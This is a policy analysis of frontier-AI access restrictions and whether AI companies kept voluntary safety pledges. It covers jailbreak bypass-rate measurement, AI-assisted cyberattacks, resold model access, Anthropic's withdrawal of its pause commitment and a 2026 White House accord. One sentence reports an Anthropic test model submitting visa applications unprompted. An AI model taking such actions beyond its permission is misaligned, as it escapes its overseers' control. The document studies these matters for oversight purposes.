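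This makes any single estimate of the lag less certain. AISI did not tune its set-up for open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A skilled group with its own tools might get a given ability from an open-weight model months before a standard test shows that the model has it. Even after the test shows this, a novice might still be unable to use the model for an attack.

Riegler and colleagues accept that restriction gains time, and consider it necessary but insufficient. They also concede that their argument gives one reason for caution about releasing a model, since a developer's tests show only what its own staff managed to get out of it, and somebody with better tools may get more. Even if few attackers can build good tools, they point out, restrictions are mainly aimed at states and organised criminals, who can. But ordinary criminals also do a great deal of damage,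 and a restriction can keep a capability from them until somebody publishes easy-to-use tools.

Their other experiment examined how to count a successful bypass. They made 225 attempts to get harmful help from each of two older models. An automated judge counted 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but one of the researchers read those answers and found nothing that would help someone cause harm. For GPT-4o, the figure was 61% from the judge and 46% from human review. Only one person read each answer, although automated graders using a stricter method also found a large difference between the models. A high bypass rate, like the one Anthropic reported for GLM-5.3, therefore doesn't show how much the attacker gained, which has to be measured separately.

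### Attacks in the autumn

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

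The rise began soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, but the timing alone does not show that the model caused it. Software makers were also publishing far more flaws and fixes by then, and attackers had been improving their tools. Price may have mattered as much as ability, because a criminal who tries thousands of badly protected companies may prefer the cheapest model that sometimes works. In AISI's July tests, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

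If the agency is right that the methods were familiar, most of these attackers did not need anything as good as Mythos Preview, and restricting it would not have stopped them. This weakens the claim that holding back the best model protects the public from most AI-assisted crime. The restriction may still have prevented rarer, more serious attacks that depend on unknown flaws.

The events of October persuaded at least one supporter of open models, Lambert (2026), to reconsider. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* described "Black October", a name people gave to a run of critical flaws made public that month, as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. The flaws are weak evidence about open models, because publishing a flaw is different from attacking with it and defenders may have found many of them. Lambert thought that even the strain on responders looked like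 a sign that the system was working. The theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in the same month is also weak evidence. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was an AI tool the thieves had hijacked, and that tool belonged to Binance.

### Resold and stolen access

A restriction can fail without anyone releasing the model if a customer resells access. The buyer uses an account that the developer opened for somebody else, so checks on the original customer's identity no longer help. For a model on general sale, the buyer still faces the safeguards, and the developer can close the account if it notices unusual activity.

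Accounts in a trusted access programme have fewer safeguards, so protection depends more on the members' security and honesty, and on the developer's monitoring.

This creates a conflict for developers that want to help small defenders, because each new member gives one more defender a better tool but also adds an account that somebody could steal or sell.

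## Whether companies keep their commitments

Developers could have ended any of the 2026 restrictions whenever they wanted, except for the limits that the US government imposed or requested in June. The case for relying on voluntary restrictions therefore depends partly on whether developers have kept their earlier promises.

A company breaks a pledge when the pledge requires something definite and the company does not do it. In February 2025, for example, xAI promised to publish its final safety framework within three months but took six. A company revises a pledge when it changes the text so that the old requirement no longer applies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it withdrew a promise to stop training under certain conditions. A pledge can also be worded so loosely that a company could hardly break it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*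 quotes the White House as saying in December that the six companies in the September accord "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January. A company whose committee never met could still claim to have tried.

Revising a commitment or wording it vaguely can leave the public with as little protection as breaking it, but only a breach shows that the company failed to keep its word.

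### The 2023 White House pledges

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had made eight promises to the White House by July 2024. The White House had not specified what would count as keeping them, so Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The three indicators for the promise to protect model weights were whether the company has security practices for the weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. Two of the researchers separately judged every company on every indicator, using only documents the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements and settled the rest with their co-authors.

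On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta met two thirds of them and Nvidia met half. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, met 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, met none of the three indicators. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but with eleven zeros and a top score of 67%, the average cannot be higher than 21%.) Some of the low scorers hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. But this promise is one of the most important for a developer that restricts a dangerous model, because anyone who steals the weights can ignore every limit on access. The companies also scored only 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI and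 Anthropic were the only two with evidence of sharing non-public safety information with the government.

A company that scored zero in this study may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight promises was about reporting to the public, and a company with excellent security may have good reasons not to describe it. The scores can also be too generous. Half of the companies did well on labelling AI-generated images and audio because they had no models that produce them. Meta received credit for protecting children because it partnered with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which they would probably have done anyway to sell them.

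The 53% is therefore best understood as the share of promised actions that an outsider could confirm more than a year after most of the companies had signed. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the pledges, which had no monitoring mechanism. They recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show completion and require each company to publish a progress report, for example after six months.

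### Late reports under the Seoul pledges

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check. Each company that signed promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to be open about how it was carrying out the framework.

xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. The draft covered future models that the company was not yet developing, and xAI wrote that it would publish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out in May that the date had passed. xAI released its new model, Grok 4, in July without a system card, and published both the card and the final framework on 20 August. This is a clear breach because xAI had set the date itself.

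It is less clear whether Google kept its commitments. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first safety report on the model about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises. Google, which had labelled the March version experimental, replied that it was keeping them. The Seoul text did not specify how soon after a release a company must report, or whether an experimental version counts. But the label made little difference to people who could already use the model during those three weeks.

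Other signatories took even longer to publish their policies. Twenty companies eventually signed, but METR counted only twelve with published policies in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. No public authority was responsible for checking, and the companies that missed the deadline faced no obvious penalty. Elon Musk signed the White House accord for xAI the following year.

### What the scorecards measure

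The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, has outside experts grade AI companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The experts' grades convert to numbers on the US grade-point scale, where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0. The table compares the results with those of the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

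| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+, then B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ both times |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+, then C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+, then C- |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F, then D- |
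| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+, then D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F both times |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, and the institute added two indicators between editions. The drops at xAI and DeepSeek are too large to dismiss for these reasons. No company received more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers its preparations for AI that could threaten humanity as a whole.

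The index mostly measures how good a company's practices are, whether or not it promised them, so a company can fail without breaking a promise or improve its grade while withdrawing one. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions, even though it had dropped the strictest rule in its framework. The graders may have valued the new reports that Anthropic promised in exchange. But overall, the institute found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

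### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the policy's central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Keeping this promise could have cost the company more than any other part of the policy.

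Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that promise. Anthropic instead committed to publishing a "frontier safety roadmap" of its plans and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covers how the company chooses outside reviewers for these reports and what access they get. It lists Anthropic's recommendations for the industry separately from the company's own plans.

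In an appendix, Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic explained that the industry had not reached the agreement about risks that the company had hoped for in 2023. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a member of Anthropic's board defended the more flexible approach as better than "tying [ourselves]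 to the mast".

The image comes from the story of Odysseus, who wanted to hear the Sirens and knew he would then want to steer towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Critics of the change could argue that a promise to pause is similarly useful only if it still holds when the company no longer wants to keep it.

Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told TIME that he welcomed the risk reports and the roadmap but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. He also took the change as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the models.

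Anthropic's argument against stopping alone is reasonable, since a pause that merely hands the lead to a less careful rival may protect nobody. But the company already had strong competitors when it made the promise, and it had presented the promise as a limit on itself. The new condition for a delay is also much harder to meet. In a close race, companies may not know which of them is leading. Even if every developer adopted the same rule, only the leader would ever have to stop, and only if it agreed that it was the leader and that the danger was significant.

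Anthropic has been fairly open about revising its policy. It lists earlier versions beside the current one and offers marked-up copies of several revisions, though its list shows none for version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. Revisions have become much more frequent, with four versions issued between September 2023 and May 2025 and another four between February and May 2026. Version 3.1 took effect five days before the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, and version 3.3 two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5. The rules were therefore still changing while Anthropic was deciding what to do with these models, but the dates alone do not show that it adjusted the rules to suit them.

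### What a rewritable promise can restrain

Suppose a company's promise requires it to hold back a model for three months, which would cost it $500 million in sales. If it released the model anyway, it would lose customers and staff, at a cost of $800 million. If the company could only keep the promise or break it, it would keep it. But if it could rewrite the promise first, and the bad publicity would cost only $100 million, it would rewrite it. A promise that the company can rewrite therefore constrains it only when keeping the promise costs less than rewriting it.

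Companies face some pressure not to rewrite their commitments. Anthropic had to explain its changes to journalists, and its critics can now quote the old text against it. Rewriting would be considerably harder if a company had to give six months' notice of any change, because it could not loosen a rule for a model it was about to sell. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would have a similar effect.

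Laws based on companies' own frameworks can give companies more reason to revise those frameworks. GovAI notes that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. California can fine a large developer that does not follow its published framework, but the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Company lawyers might also recommend vaguer promises to reduce the risk of a fine.

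### When companies did bear a cost

Companies have sometimes accepted lost revenue or delays that they could have avoided. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market, which Amodei said hurt the company commercially. OpenAI twice paused some of its training and abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Rugaber and colleagues, Sam Altman told CNBC the day after OpenAI abandoned Astra that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

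The decisions to stop GPT-6.1 Astra and restrict Mythos Preview suggest that developers do not always sell whatever they can, but they are weaker evidence that companies keep their promises. Showing that a promise restrained a company would take a case in which it made a sacrifice because a rule written beforehand required it. OpenAI's framework did not obviously cover the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview six weeks after withdrawing its promise to pause. Both companies appear to have used their judgement, and either could judge differently next time without breaking a promise.

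Anthropic's policy required stronger protections for models that might help people make biological or similar weapons. In 2025, the company applied them to Claude Opus 4, although it was not certain that the model was capable enough to require them. The rule seems to have worked as intended, but Anthropic had to pay only for safeguards and could still sell the model.

The Pentagon imposed a heavier penalty on Anthropic in February 2026, labelling it a supply-chain risk for refusing to remove its guardrails. In the same month, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development. It kept a limit on how customers could use its models despite the penalty, but dropped a potentially costly limit on its own development. Believing that a company is sincere is therefore not enough to predict which promises it will keep.

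It is also hard to tell how much these decisions cost, because companies rarely publish what they would have earned, and well-publicised restraint can improve their reputation with customers and regulators. OpenAI had a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra on sale in seven weeks. Outsiders also hear mainly about the models that companies held back, and much less about the times managers overruled staff who recommended a delay. A count of known sacrifices would therefore make companies look more reliable than they are.

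### What has come of the September accord

The accord promised an overseer, and President Trump named one on 4 October, five days after the signing. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, would run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, would build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

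That week the leaders of the task force also warned the companies that late notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The warning specified no penalty, but after the export-control order in June, companies had reason to think that officials could find a way to penalize them.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the six companies agreed on the deadlines below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) summarises the White House statement that lists them. The last column shows what a company could leave undone without missing the deadline.

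| Deadline | What each company committed to | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How large the team is |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, and when the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
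| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the committee actually meets |

None of these dates had passed by 6 December, so it was too early to say whether the companies would meet them. The deadlines are more precise than the 2023 pledges, because whether a company has an auditor on 1 January is a yes-or-no question. But they mostly require companies to set up the process, and none requires a finding about any model. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the new controls are supposed to monitor. The task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

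The auditors could be the weakest part of the arrangement. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or exclude the greatest risks from the audit, and customers might still take a favourable report as approval of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial ties before they start, use published criteria and submit their work to outside review. Desai runs a company that sells accredited audits of this kind and would profit from stricter requirements, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

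Government testers could in principle check the auditors' work. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, which the administration now calls the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has the expertise. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The White House negotiated the accord and has praised the companies for policing themselves, so testers who answer to it may find it awkward to report that a signatory has failed.
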